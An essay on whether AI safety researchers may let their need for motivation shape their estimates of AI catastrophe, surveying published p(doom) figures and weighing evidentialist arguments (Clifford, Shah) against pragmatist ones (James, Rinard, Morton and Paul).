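# Separating credence from motivation when choosing AI safety strategy

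## What a probability of AI catastrophe is used for

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many people in the field estimate what insiders call "p(doom)", which *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People with a high p(doom) need the estimate to choose what to do, but they also have to keep working while believing it, which can be hard. This raises the question of whether their need to keep going should be allowed to influence the estimate.

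### Credence, calibration and strategy

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and is usually quoted as a percentage. A person's credences are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims they give 70% to come true. Judging calibration therefore takes many forecasts, and a forecast of extinction is a particularly bad test. If someone gives 10% to extinction by 2036 and it doesn't happen, we learn very little about their calibration, because forecasters who said 1% or 30% would also have expected humanity to survive. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to check the forecast.

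Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof. She is right that a p(doom) is not a measurement, but if the person who holds it also answers enough questions that will resolve, we can judge their record on those. One such question, from a May and June 2026 survey covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, and the median "superforecaster" (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave it 70%.

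Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Strategy here means choosing which research to do, whether to seek a slowdown in AI development, and what to fund. Researchers also disagree on these choices. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* summarises a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted slower progress on the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the present pace.

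### The published estimates

The estimates differ widely. In September 2026 Scribner listed several that public figures had given, some of them much earlier. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told CNN in August 2026 that he would say 10% to 20%, but added that anybody who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gives no figure but thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

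More estimates appeared in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Scripps News that he thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

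Surveys collect estimates from many people, which shows how widely they vary. The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, quotes a December 2024 survey in which the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1%, 10% and 25%. A Nordic poll of 50 researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet followed in November 2026. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the probability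 of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60% to 80%, others called the risk low, and a third group thought that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

Some of this conflict comes from people answering different questions. "Doom" can mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses, or that humans lose control of their future and live on. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He puts a 20% probability on the first AIs past that point wanting to do so. If they do not, he puts 30% on some other permanent curtailment of human potential, such as a dictatorship with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way. The combined probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or about 44%. He could honestly report either 20% or 44%, depending on what the person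 asking means by "doom".

At the other end, some estimates count fairly small events as catastrophes. In a chart in Scribner's article, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from "dangerous AI capabilities" between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The chart comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in which a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic, so the 21.5% isn't comparable to Hubinger's 10%.

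A probability of AI catastrophe depends as much on the conditions it assumes as on how catastrophe is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says that superintelligent AI would go catastrophically wrong, a claim that is also conditional on humanity building it with current methods and understanding.

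Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard University, using a version of the AI Impacts question. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the AI researchers' 2023 median. The paper attributes the gap partly to the kind of person who goes to such an event, and partly to changed wording, a multiple-choice format and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

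Still, differences in wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. Researchers in the December 2024 survey answered the same question, and the top quarter's answers were at least twenty-five times the bottom quarter's. These researchers disagree about the world, even though they have had years to discuss it.

The figure of 10% recurs. Scher gives the researchers' median as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", though the survey question usually quoted from AI Impacts also covers disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median was 10.0%, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human experts' estimates had ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers do not treat this as independent confirmation.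 The models probably echo published polls in their training data. People read those polls too, so someone who settles on 10% may be repeating the field's usual figure without adding evidence.

All this makes the probability imprecise. Harford (2026) jokes in *The problem with P(doom)* that when there are too many considerations to keep in one's head, one can always make up a number. A person whose evidence fits anything from 5% to 50% can choose the low or high end to suit their motives without contradicting any fact they know.

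### Two routes from a number to an outcome

People's credence in an AI catastrophe can affect whether it happens, because they use it to choose a plan and because it changes how hard they work on that plan. An accurate credence helps them choose well, while optimism is said to make them work harder.

Overestimating a plan's chance of success may increase motivation, but it can also lead to choosing a worse plan. Suppose a founder has a year's savings and can build booking software for either hospitals or dentists. Judging by similar companies, her firm has a 10% chance of surviving with the hospital product and a 30% chance with the dental product (the figures are invented). If she believes those figures, she builds for dentists. If she has talked herself into 50% for hospitals, she builds for hospitals, and her real chance falls from 30% to 10%. Her enthusiasm would have to triple that chance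 just to match the dental product.

Now suppose she has chosen dentists, and the 30% estimate discourages her. She stops calling after the third refusal and spends her Fridays looking for a job. The 30% came from founders who did neither, so her own chance is now perhaps 15%. If she had believed her chance was 80%, she would have kept calling, and that false belief would have kept her chance 15 points higher.

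The same optimism loses her 20 points in one place and gains her 15 in another. She can't just be accurate until she makes her choice and optimistic afterwards, because she will have more choices to make. She still has to decide whether to borrow against her flat and when to close the firm, and she needs the 30% again for those decisions.

The choice between AI safety plans usually depends on how much each would change the probability of catastrophe, p(doom), rather than on p(doom) itself. Alexander thinks that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would leave p(doom) 20 percentage points lower than a mediocre team rushed by its company. He also thinks that if the United States decided today to negotiate a pause in AI development with China, the talks would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed one. A funder who shares both views has a strong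 case for paying for alignment teams. A funder who thinks the teams' methods are hopeless may prefer the pause, even at 15%. If either funder shades an estimate to feel better, the money could go to a different plan.

A low estimate of the total p(doom) can also mislead, because the estimator has usually assumed that somebody will address the danger. The optimists in the L.A. Times' account point to nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug, where people and governments averted the feared disaster by adjusting and fixing problems as they arose. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel likewise expected warning events to bring protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. These may be good reasons for a low estimate, but they are poor reasons to stop safety work, because the estimate depends on that work being done.

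How large the effect on effort is, and whether it depends on belief at all, are questions for psychology. The founder's 15 points are an assumption. If she could have kept telephoning while believing the 30% figure, the argument for the false belief fails.

### Four things that go by the name of optimism

When people urge each other to be more optimistic, they may be talking about what to believe, what to assume in planning, what to feel, or what to tell others. Strictly, optimism is a high credence that things will go well, so it concerns only belief. Hope, by contrast, means wanting an outcome one thinks possible and giving it a place in one's thought and action, whatever its probability. The founder can consistently believe 30%, order servers on the assumption that twenty dentists will sign up (she has to order some number), feel cheerful, and tell her bank 30%. If she tells the bank 80%,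 she is lying, even though her private credence is sound.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar division, asking separately what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. The writer puts the chance of things going well if someone builds superintelligence at perhaps 3% or 5%. The essay rejects distorting beliefs for comfort, or finding hope because "there's a chance". The writer still keeps working in case some assumption is wrong or humanity gets lucky, and calls this "creating space for miracles". This is hope under the definition above, though the writer is wary of the word. The essay advises readers to let themselves feel grief and fear, without fighting these feelings or letting them change their beliefs.

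Credence and motivation are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The same writer suspects that in depression the brain withdraws motivation from a course it thinks will fail, so beliefs affect mood and effort. Low mood also makes every forecast gloomier, so feelings affect beliefs too. The writer admits to a temptation to push p(doom) up, because certainty is easier to bear than uncertainty and bad news hurts less if one has already given up. Motives can therefore raise a person's p(doom) as well as lower it, since some people find despair comforting.

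People may have strategic reasons for the probability they state publicly. The L.A. Times mentions cynics who think AI companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep out smaller rivals. If they are right, a public p(doom) is a competitive tactic and little evidence of what the person stating it believes. Even an honest estimate can change when others repeat it. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, which runs to 2036, but the summary at the top of the same L.A. Times article gives the period as "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

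### Five answers

People give five main answers to whether the need for motivation may influence a credence. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for or against a belief, so a person's morale has no bearing on what they should think the odds are. Pragmatists about belief hold that the benefits of a belief can also be reasons to hold it, particularly when holding it helps to make it true. A third view is that people don't need optimism, because they can hope and work for an outcome they think improbable. A fourth is to change the goal, so that a person facing poor odds aims to improve them by some amount and counts that as achievement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed this in his 2022 post "Death With Dignity". The fifth is to act on a hopeful assumption while reporting honest odds. The computer scientist Boaz Barak comes close to this in *You will be OK*, where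 he separates his prediction from his working hypothesis.

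## The view that belief should answer only to evidence

### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician William Clifford gave the best-known defence of evidentialism. He presented it to London's Metaphysical Society in 1876 and published a different version the next year, according to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He has heard that she may not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that she has come home from every earlier voyage, trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and stops suspecting the builders and contractors. By the day she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

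Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The man was sincere, but he had acquired his belief by stifling his doubts, and he had no right to it on the evidence he had. Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made this voyage and many others safely. The owner's guilt would diminish "not one jot," he says, because the owner formed his belief in the same way on the same evidence and was only lucky that the ship was safe.

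Clifford's lucky shipowner is the more useful comparison for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because events test these forecasts poorly. Suppose the head of an AI company persuades himself that the chance of catastrophe is 1% when his evidence supports 15%, and nothing goes wrong. On Clifford's view, the good outcome doesn't vindicate him.

Clifford's second story is about people who believe the worst too readily. Agitators on an island accuse the teachers of an unpopular religion of stealing children from their guardians. A commission investigates and clears the accused, and the agitators could easily have found the same evidence if they had looked. Clifford says the agitators would have been no more honourable if the accused had turned out to be guilty. A campaigner who lets her p(doom) drift upwards because fear keeps her campaigning is in the same position as the agitators.

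One reply is that we should judge only what people do, not what they believe. The owner could have felt certain that his ship was sound and still had it inspected. Clifford agrees that he had a duty to inspect it, but thinks he would have done it badly, because nobody who holds a strong belief, or even wishes to hold one, can investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. This is a problem for an AI researcher who believes whatever keeps her working and relies on careful testing to protect everyone else. She designs the tests and decides when she has run enough. If she is already sure that her method works, she will probably stop too soon.

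### The people who rely on a credence

Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He extends this rule from two dramatic cases to all beliefs by arguing that no belief is private. People inherit a common stock of ideas and pass it on, and even a villager's remarks in the alehouse can help to keep a superstition alive. Clifford also worries that someone who believes things because they are comforting gets worse at weighing evidence, and that his friends, seeing that he is careless about the truth, stop taking care to tell it to him.

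This view is overstated as a universal rule. A woman who believes on thin evidence that her grandmother was a fine dancer doesn't seem to wrong anyone, and William James, in his reply to Clifford, described cases in which believing beyond the evidence does no harm or even does good. But the argument about AI doesn't need the universal rule. A credence about AI catastrophe is much more like the belief of Clifford's shipowner than the granddaughter's, because other people will act on it and bear the risk if it is wrong.

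Suppose a researcher's evidence supports a 10% chance that her method for detecting deception will work on the next generation of AI systems. To keep her spirits up, she has come to believe 30%. A funder asks, and she sincerely says 30%. The funder then funds her project over a similar one whose leader said 20%. A colleague drops his own backup method because hers looks promising, and a government official who was considering a delay to new models decides the delay can wait. Any of them could divide her estimate by three if they knew she had tripled it, but nobody has told them.

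She can't easily tell them, either. If she thought 10% was the right figure, she would no longer believe 30%. So being honest about what she believes doesn't solve the problem.

The duty to base beliefs only on evidence applies even to researchers whom officials would never consult. AI Impacts' 2023 survey reported the median of 1,321 answers, so obscure researchers helped set a figure that others now quote. Random errors in their answers would tend to cancel out, but if many of them had lowered their estimates to keep up morale, the median would have fallen too, and readers would have had no way to tell.

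### Whether a benefit can be a reason to believe

Clifford treats wishful belief as a moral wrong. Other evidentialists argue that the benefit of a belief is not the right sort of thing to be a reason for holding it. Many philosophers define a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, argues that this definition fails to distinguish two sets of considerations, only one of which is the proper kind of reason for the attitude. *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons* (2005), a blog post on her article, illustrates the difference with an offer of a million dollars to believe that grass is blue. The money is what Hieronymi calls an extrinsic reason, because it bears on whether the belief would be good to have, whereas a constitutive reason would bear on whether grass is blue.

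"I would work harder if I thought we had a 60% chance" is an extrinsic reason too. It is a fact about the speaker's productivity, and it leaves open how hard alignment is. (The harder work might itself improve the chance, and James's defence of useful beliefs draws on cases of that sort.)

The philosopher Nishi Shah tries to prove that only evidence can be a reason for belief. Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, starts from a feature of our thinking that he calls transparency. If you ask yourself whether to believe that it is snowing, you immediately find yourself asking whether it is snowing, and you look outside. How pleasant the belief would be doesn't come into it. His argument then runs as follows:

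1. A consideration is a reason for someone to believe a claim only if they could believe the claim for that reason.
2. They could believe it for that reason only if the consideration could move them towards the belief as a premise in their deliberation about whether to believe it.
3. By transparency, only considerations that bear on whether the claim is true can move them in this way.
4. Therefore only evidence can be a reason for belief.

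Shah calls the principle in the first two steps the deliberative constraint on reasons. It rests on the idea that reasons must be able to guide people. It might be wonderful if you jumped over the moon, but it makes no sense to say you have a reason to.

Pragmatists such as Richard Foley accept transparency but reject the constraint. In their view, we may have good practical reasons for a belief, and it is just a fact about human psychology that we can't reach the belief by thinking about them. Shah replies that they then owe us an explanation of transparency, and he rejects each candidate. Our desire for true beliefs can't explain it, because a husband whose desire not to know about his wife's affair is stronger than his desire for the truth still has to ask whether she is faithful when he asks himself whether to believe it. The claim that only evidence ever causes human beliefs also fails,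 because people sometimes believe things out of wishful thinking.

Shah's own explanation is that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, under which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to believe something is already applying that standard. Supposing and imagining have no such standard, so we can suppose that it is snowing without looking outside.

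There are good objections to this argument. *A new argument for pragmatism?*, a reply to Shah, contends that the deliberative constraint is a problem for evidentialists too. Suppose a father is psychologically incapable of accepting that his son committed a burglary. Fingerprint evidence could never convince him, so by the constraint it gives him no reason to believe his son is guilty, which seems absurd. A critic can also grant that only true beliefs are correct but deny that correctness is the only source of reasons. In a family quiz, the correct answer is the true one, but a mother may have a reason to give a wrong one so that her daughter wins. Shah could reply that she can decide to give a wrong answer but can't decide in the same way to believe it, which brings the dispute back to transparency. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, defends pragmatism but doubts that any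 argument for it could convince people initially inclined to evidentialism.

Pragmatists can also argue that evidence matters only because true beliefs are useful. If that were so, evidence and morale would both be means to our ends, and we could trade one against the other. The philosopher Thomas Kelly opposes this view. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (2002), he asks whether a belief's likely benefits or harms can make it more or less rational. He later argued that rational belief can't be merely a matter of taking effective means to one's ends, even when the end is knowledge.

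A man who has chosen not to learn the sex of his unborn child overhears the midwife say "she". The information serves none of his goals, and he wanted not to have it. He still has an excellent reason to believe that the child is a girl, so that reason can't come from his goals. A defender of the means-to-ends view can answer that the relevant goals belong to the groups we are members of, which need reliable information even when one member doesn't want it. That answer gives little help to a researcher who wants to raise her credence for the sake of morale, because she belongs to a field that is trying to find out how dangerous AI is.

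### Bringing a belief about

Shah's argument applies to the question of what to believe, but not to the question of what belief to bring about, and this limit matters for AI researchers. He discusses Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is in our interest because the possible reward is infinite. A man called Bob accepts the wager. He can't conclude from it that God exists, but he can conclude that he ought to take a pill that will make him believe it. His reasoning ends in an intention to take the pill, and the pill produces the belief. Shah concedes that if the debate were about what belief to bring about, "the pragmatist would win hands down".

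Researchers can't knowingly reason from "I would sleep better" to "the risk is 5%". But they can choose optimistic colleagues and skip pessimistic papers, which can change their beliefs as a belief-inducing pill would, only more slowly. Clifford's argument counts against doing this, because funders and officials will rely on the resulting credence however the researcher came by it, but Shah's argument does not. Shah thinks his defence of evidentialism is more secure than Clifford's because it doesn't rest on claims about the moral consequences of belief, but evidentialists need such claims to object to researchers influencing their own beliefs in this way.

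### The exchange under "Little Echo"

Many AI safety writers are evidentialists by habit, particularly on LessWrong, where people commonly think of beliefs as predictions. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky advises readers to ask what each belief leads them to expect, and to discard any that lead them to expect nothing. *The Path of the Rationalist* applies the same attitude to credences: wanting the next ball to be white is no reason to think it will be. *Beliefs Are For True Things* explicitly rules out believing something because it is useful.

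This view came up in December 2025 in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Little Echo*. Its writer had attended that year's Secular Solstice in Berkeley, an evening of songs and reflection with the theme "I don't think we're going to make it". The writer agrees with Raymond Arnold, who ran the event, that humanity is not favoured to survive sufficiently advanced AI, and says they act accordingly. Yet the writer keeps having the defiant thought "I believe that we will win", a line from an advertisement for the United States men's team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team didn't win.

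One commenter answered with a line they attributed to Yudkowsky: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." The quotation continues with the advice that if you need a good thing to happen, you should use a plan. The attribution is second-hand, but the line fits what Yudkowsky has written elsewhere.

The same commenter thinks the slogan can be defended, and cites Anna Salamon's 2024 post "Believing In". At an early test session of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, Salamon and her colleagues asked volunteers to write down something they believed. They expected predictions, and got answers such as "the environment" and "kindness". Salamon first took this for confusion, but later decided that people use "belief" for two useful things, one concerned with prediction and the other with what they want to invest in, and that a person can do both at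 once. On this reading, "I believe that we will win" expresses a commitment, though it is still worded as a forecast. The slogan might mislead someone who heard it alone, but not readers of the post it comes from, which also gives the grim odds.

Another commenter suggested that exaggerated certainty can help a group commit to a project. In the commenter's example, some friends want to start a band, and each thinks it worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 50%. Each privately puts the chance at 70% if everyone stays and near zero if anyone leaves. They also expect that somebody's estimate will fall below 50% and that this person will then quit. If they all declare "I'm certain we'll succeed", they stake their reputations on staying, and they may trust each other enough to begin. The commenter admits that outsiders may believe them and make bad investments, and that members may come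 to see voicing doubt as a betrayal.

One reply was that people can bind themselves to a policy without changing what they prefer, as they do when they sign a contract. The friends could each say "70%, if we all stay" and put down a deposit that they lose by leaving. This gives them the trust they need without misleading anyone else. It also follows the advice in Yudkowsky's line, because the friends would build that trust with a plan, where before they had relied on a belief, their certainty.

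### What evidentialists leave free

Evidentialists restrict only belief, so a researcher with a pessimistic credence still has a lot of freedom. She can work on a project that she gives a 5% chance of success, for instance because success would matter enormously and nobody else is trying it. Clifford says we often have a duty to act on probabilities that don't justify belief, because we get better evidence by acting and observing the results. The researcher can also suppose for planning purposes that her project will succeed, since a supposition doesn't have to be true.

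Her feelings are largely her own business too. Evidentialism doesn't require anyone who believes in a high risk to be miserable. (The distinction between proper and improper reasons may extend beyond belief, however. Kelly thinks that the lessons about belief have implications for regret, desire and fear, and a bribe does seem as poor a reason to be afraid of a kitten as to believe that it is dangerous.)

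Attention is a harder case, because what people attend to affects what they come to believe. A researcher who stops reading AI news after dinner is protecting her sleep, but if she avoids a paper because it might refute her method, she is doing what Clifford condemns in the man who avoids books that question his beliefs.

### When the evidence fits several credences

Evidentialism seems to assume that the evidence settles what to believe, but the evidence on AI catastrophe is too imprecise to do that. If a researcher's evidence is consistent with any probability from 5% to 25%, why shouldn't she choose 5% and sleep better?

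If a researcher can't choose between 5% and 25% on the evidence, her honest estimate of the risk is the whole range. Some evidentialists would say instead that the evidence always supports exactly one credence and she hasn't finished weighing it, but this is hard to apply when nobody can say what the right figure is. For example, a regulator might require outside audits if the risk is above 10%. If the researcher says "5% to 25%", the regulator can see that the threshold falls inside the range, and may order the audits or pay for more research. If she says "5%", the regulator skips the audits.

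Suppose someone faces a hundred such questions, and the true frequencies are spread across her ranges. If she always chooses the comfortable end, her estimates will be too hopeful on average, even though each one is compatible with her evidence. When she needs a single number, she can avoid this by choosing a rule beforehand, such as taking the middle of the range.

The objection does show that the evidence alone isn't grounds for faulting someone who privately thinks of the risk as 5%. The stronger complaint is about what happens when she reports that figure or bases decisions on it.

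### Whether the duty can be outweighed

Most duties can be overridden, and the duty to believe on the evidence may be too. Piller (2016), in *Evidentialism, Transparency, and Commitments*, discusses Sarah Stroud's idea that friendship can legitimately affect belief. If a shopkeeper accuses your friend of stealing from the till, you will handle the evidence differently than a stranger would, and perhaps you should. Piller contrasts this with transparency, the principle that you can find out whether to believe your friend is a thief only by considering whether he is one.

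An evidentialist can accept most of what friendship seems to require. You owe a friend accused of wrongdoing a search for innocent explanations, and perhaps your silence in public, but you can give both without concluding that the friend is innocent. A researcher at an AI company may likewise feel that she owes her colleagues some faith in their safety work. She can owe them a fair hearing, but her case for believing more than the evidence supports is weaker than the friend's, because her misplaced faith would harm people outside her relationship with her colleagues.

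A false belief could also have very large benefits. If one man's unfounded confidence would prevent a massacre, few people would blame him for it, though Clifford allows no exceptions. Shah says he knows of no compelling argument that truth is always more desirable than happiness or virtue. So it seems that the duty to believe only on evidence can be outweighed.

It is much harder to show that the duty to follow the evidence is outweighed in a particular case than to show that it can be outweighed. A researcher who claims the exception has to argue that her extra effort will reduce the risk by more than other people's misinformed decisions will increase it. She needs accurate estimates of both, and once she has raised her credence beyond the evidence she can no longer check her argument properly. Like Clifford's shipowner, she is also deciding on behalf of people who haven't agreed to the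 risk. If she warned her funders that she tends to be too hopeful, they could at least discount her figures.

The exception is most plausible for someone whose estimates nobody relies on, such as a volunteer who stuffs envelopes for a campaign and has no say in its demands. It is least plausible for the researchers whose figures officials quote.

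## The view that a useful belief can be justified by its use

### Pascal and James

The best-known early argument for pragmatism about belief is the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Any nonzero probability that God exists, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected gain, so belief always looks like the better bet. A common reply is that the same reasoning applies to every religion that promises an infinite reward, including religions that forbid one another. Even if that reply fails, believing in God has no effect on whether God exists.

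James makes a more limited claim in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*. He holds that we may let our feelings decide between two hypotheses when the intellect can't settle the matter and the choice, which he calls an option, is living, forced and momentous. An option is living if both hypotheses have some appeal to the person deciding. (He thinks a choice between theosophy and Islam would be a dead option for his audience.) An option is forced if there is no way to avoid choosing. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a set of course notes on the essay, points out that "do it now or don't do it now" is always forced, because declining to answer has the same effect as refusing. An option is momentous if a great deal depends on it, especially if the chance won't come again. The notes give the example of a caller who offers you a year's free travel in Europe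 and Asia if you say yes at once.

This view gives less support to optimistic estimates of AI risk than it appears to. Deciding by Friday whether to take a job in AI safety may well be a forced option. But a researcher doesn't have to choose between believing the risk is 5% and believing it is 25%, because they can report the whole range.

James's climber is more useful to the pragmatist because, unlike Pascal's believer, he changes the odds by believing. In "The Sentiment of Rationality", from the same collection, a man climbing in the Alps can escape his position only by a dangerous leap. He has never made such a jump and has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, he will jump cleanly and probably land, but if he dwells on his doubts, he will hesitate until he is tired and trembling, and then fall.

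### Treating belief like action

Present-day pragmatists argue that a belief's usefulness can be a reason to hold it even when believing doesn't change the odds. Susanna Rinard's view, Equal Treatment, is that the same general principles govern what we should do and what we should believe, as Britt (2020) reports in *Against Equal Treatment*. If the benefits of carrying an umbrella can justify carrying one, the benefits of a belief can justify holding it. Rinard also argues, in *Against the New Evidentialists*, that evidentialists set such demanding conditions for counting as a reason that benefits couldn't be reasons for action either, which nobody in the debate accepts. Singh, in *Evidentialism Doesn’t Make an Exception for Belief*, denies that evidentialists single belief out.

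Stephanie Leary argues that evidentialists, who agree that a benefit can be a reason to act, must explain why it can't be a reason to believe. She thinks Shah's appeal to belief's standard of correctness doesn't settle this, because we can still ask why having such a standard should prevent benefits from being reasons too.

The philosophers Barry Maguire and Jack Woods offer an answer to that question in *The Game of Belief* (2020), which compares believing with playing chess. Suppose someone threatens to punch you on the nose if you move your knight to a certain square. The rules and strategy of chess determine whether the move is a good one, regardless of the punch. Whether you ought to make the move also depends on how much winning matters. In a world championship you might accept the punch, but in a friendly game you would move something else.

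In their view, evidence determines which belief is correct, much as chess strategy determines which move is correct. Only practical reasons determine what a person really ought to believe, though we usually have excellent practical reasons to believe what is correct. So if a researcher's evidence supports a 10% chance that her method will work, 10% is the correct credence even if believing 30% would cheer her up. They leave open whether she ought to have the correct credence.

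*Why Belief is No Game* (2021) rejects this view. One obvious difficulty is that people can give up chess but can't give up having beliefs. Someone who stops caring about evidence will still fall through thin ice. Maguire and Woods can reply that falling through ice is a practical matter and shows how strong our practical reasons for correct belief usually are.

### Whether evidence and benefit can be weighed together

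If evidence and benefits are both reasons for belief, we should be able to say what someone ought to believe when they conflict. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues that there is no good way to combine the two kinds of reason.

He starts with ties. If you have equally good reasons to take either of two routes home, you may take either. But if you have equally good evidence that the number of books in an office is odd and that it is even, you may not pick one and have to suspend judgement. Suppose someone offers you $1,000 to believe the number is odd, or $1,000 to believe it is even. If money can be a reason for belief, you may choose either, but you shouldn't suspend judgement, because that earns you nothing. Pragmatists need to explain why ties in evidence and ties in money work differently when both are supposed to be reasons for the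 same belief. Their opponents can say that the money is a reason for an action, namely getting yourself to hold the belief, and that ties between actions always leave you free to choose.

Berker then tries several rules for combining evidential and practical reasons for belief. One is to add up everything that favours each belief and compare the totals. But if both totals are 10, the rule gives the same verdict whether the 10 came from evidence or from cash, even though a tie in evidence calls for suspending judgement and a tie in cash rules it out.

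Another rule lets benefits count only when the evidence is tied. Suppose it is tied, and someone offers you $1,000 either to believe the number is odd or to suspend judgement. The rule permits either, though suspending judgement seems clearly better.

A more complicated rule settles the evidence first, then treats the result as one weighty reason among the practical ones. Suppose a tyrant will burn down a village if you believe a certain number is odd. At first the evidence favors even, so you ought to believe the number is even. Then the evidence becomes balanced, so you ought to suspend judgement. Finally you get strong evidence that the number is odd, but the threat to the village outweighs it. You now have no reason to prefer suspending judgement to believing the number is even, so you may believe it is even. Under this rule, extra evidence that the number is odd has made it acceptable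 to believe it is even.

Maguire and Woods reply that we never weigh evidence against money directly. In their example, your evidence strongly suggests that cutting a green wire will blow up a building, and someone offers you $50 not to believe it. The evidence shows which belief is correct, the danger gives you a practical reason to hold the correct belief, and that reason easily outweighs the $50. However, Berker had already considered a view with this structure, and argues that it leads to the same odd result as the tyrant case.

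The pragmatist can avoid that result by saying that being nearly right also has value, so suspending judgement is better than believing against the evidence. Berker thinks such repairs make the theory arbitrary. They look less arbitrary when applied to credences, because being wrong by 5 percentage points usually does less damage than being wrong by 50. *Epistemic vs Practical Balancing of Reasons* (2021) instead challenges Berker's starting point, arguing that either practical reasons can also require us to choose neither option, or evidence never requires this.

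Even if Berker is right, his argument, like Shah's, does not settle whether a researcher should make herself believe 30%. That depends on the harm to the people who rely on her figure, as a careful pragmatist would agree.

### Demanding more evidence before giving up

Some philosophers think that practical needs can affect belief without counting as reasons for it. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, begin by observing that people often abandon difficult goals because they have lost confidence, even though they value the goals as much as ever. A doctoral student gets a poor grade on a paper she worked hard on, misses several deadlines and waits a long time for her advisers' comments. These setbacks are painful, but they are also evidence that she may fail.

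Suppose she values a doctorate at 100 and a law career at 60, and has a 90% chance of succeeding in law (these figures are invented). Law has an expected value of 54, so she should stay if her chance of getting the doctorate is above 54%. If her credence moves between 50% and 65% as good and bad news arrives, she will leave the first time it falls below 54%, even though it might have been back at 60% a month later. People who decide this way will rarely finish anything that takes years.

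Morton and Paul's solution concerns the evidential threshold, their term for how strong new evidence must be before a person changes her belief. We already vary this threshold. For example, we want better evidence about whether the bank is open when the answer matters more. Morton and Paul also think the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response. They would first exclude any threshold that does badly by the standards of accuracy and knowledge. If several remain, a person may use the one that best serves her goals. Once she has committed to a difficult goal, that will usually be a higher threshold, because it protects her from despairing too early.

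An onlooker has no such need, because he doesn't have to decide whether to carry on. A few bad results may reasonably lower his confidence in the student while hers stays the same. The student is in the onlooker's position before she commits to a subject. If she is choosing between English, physics and political science, she may rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once she has chosen physics, one bad exam shouldn't be enough to make her leave.

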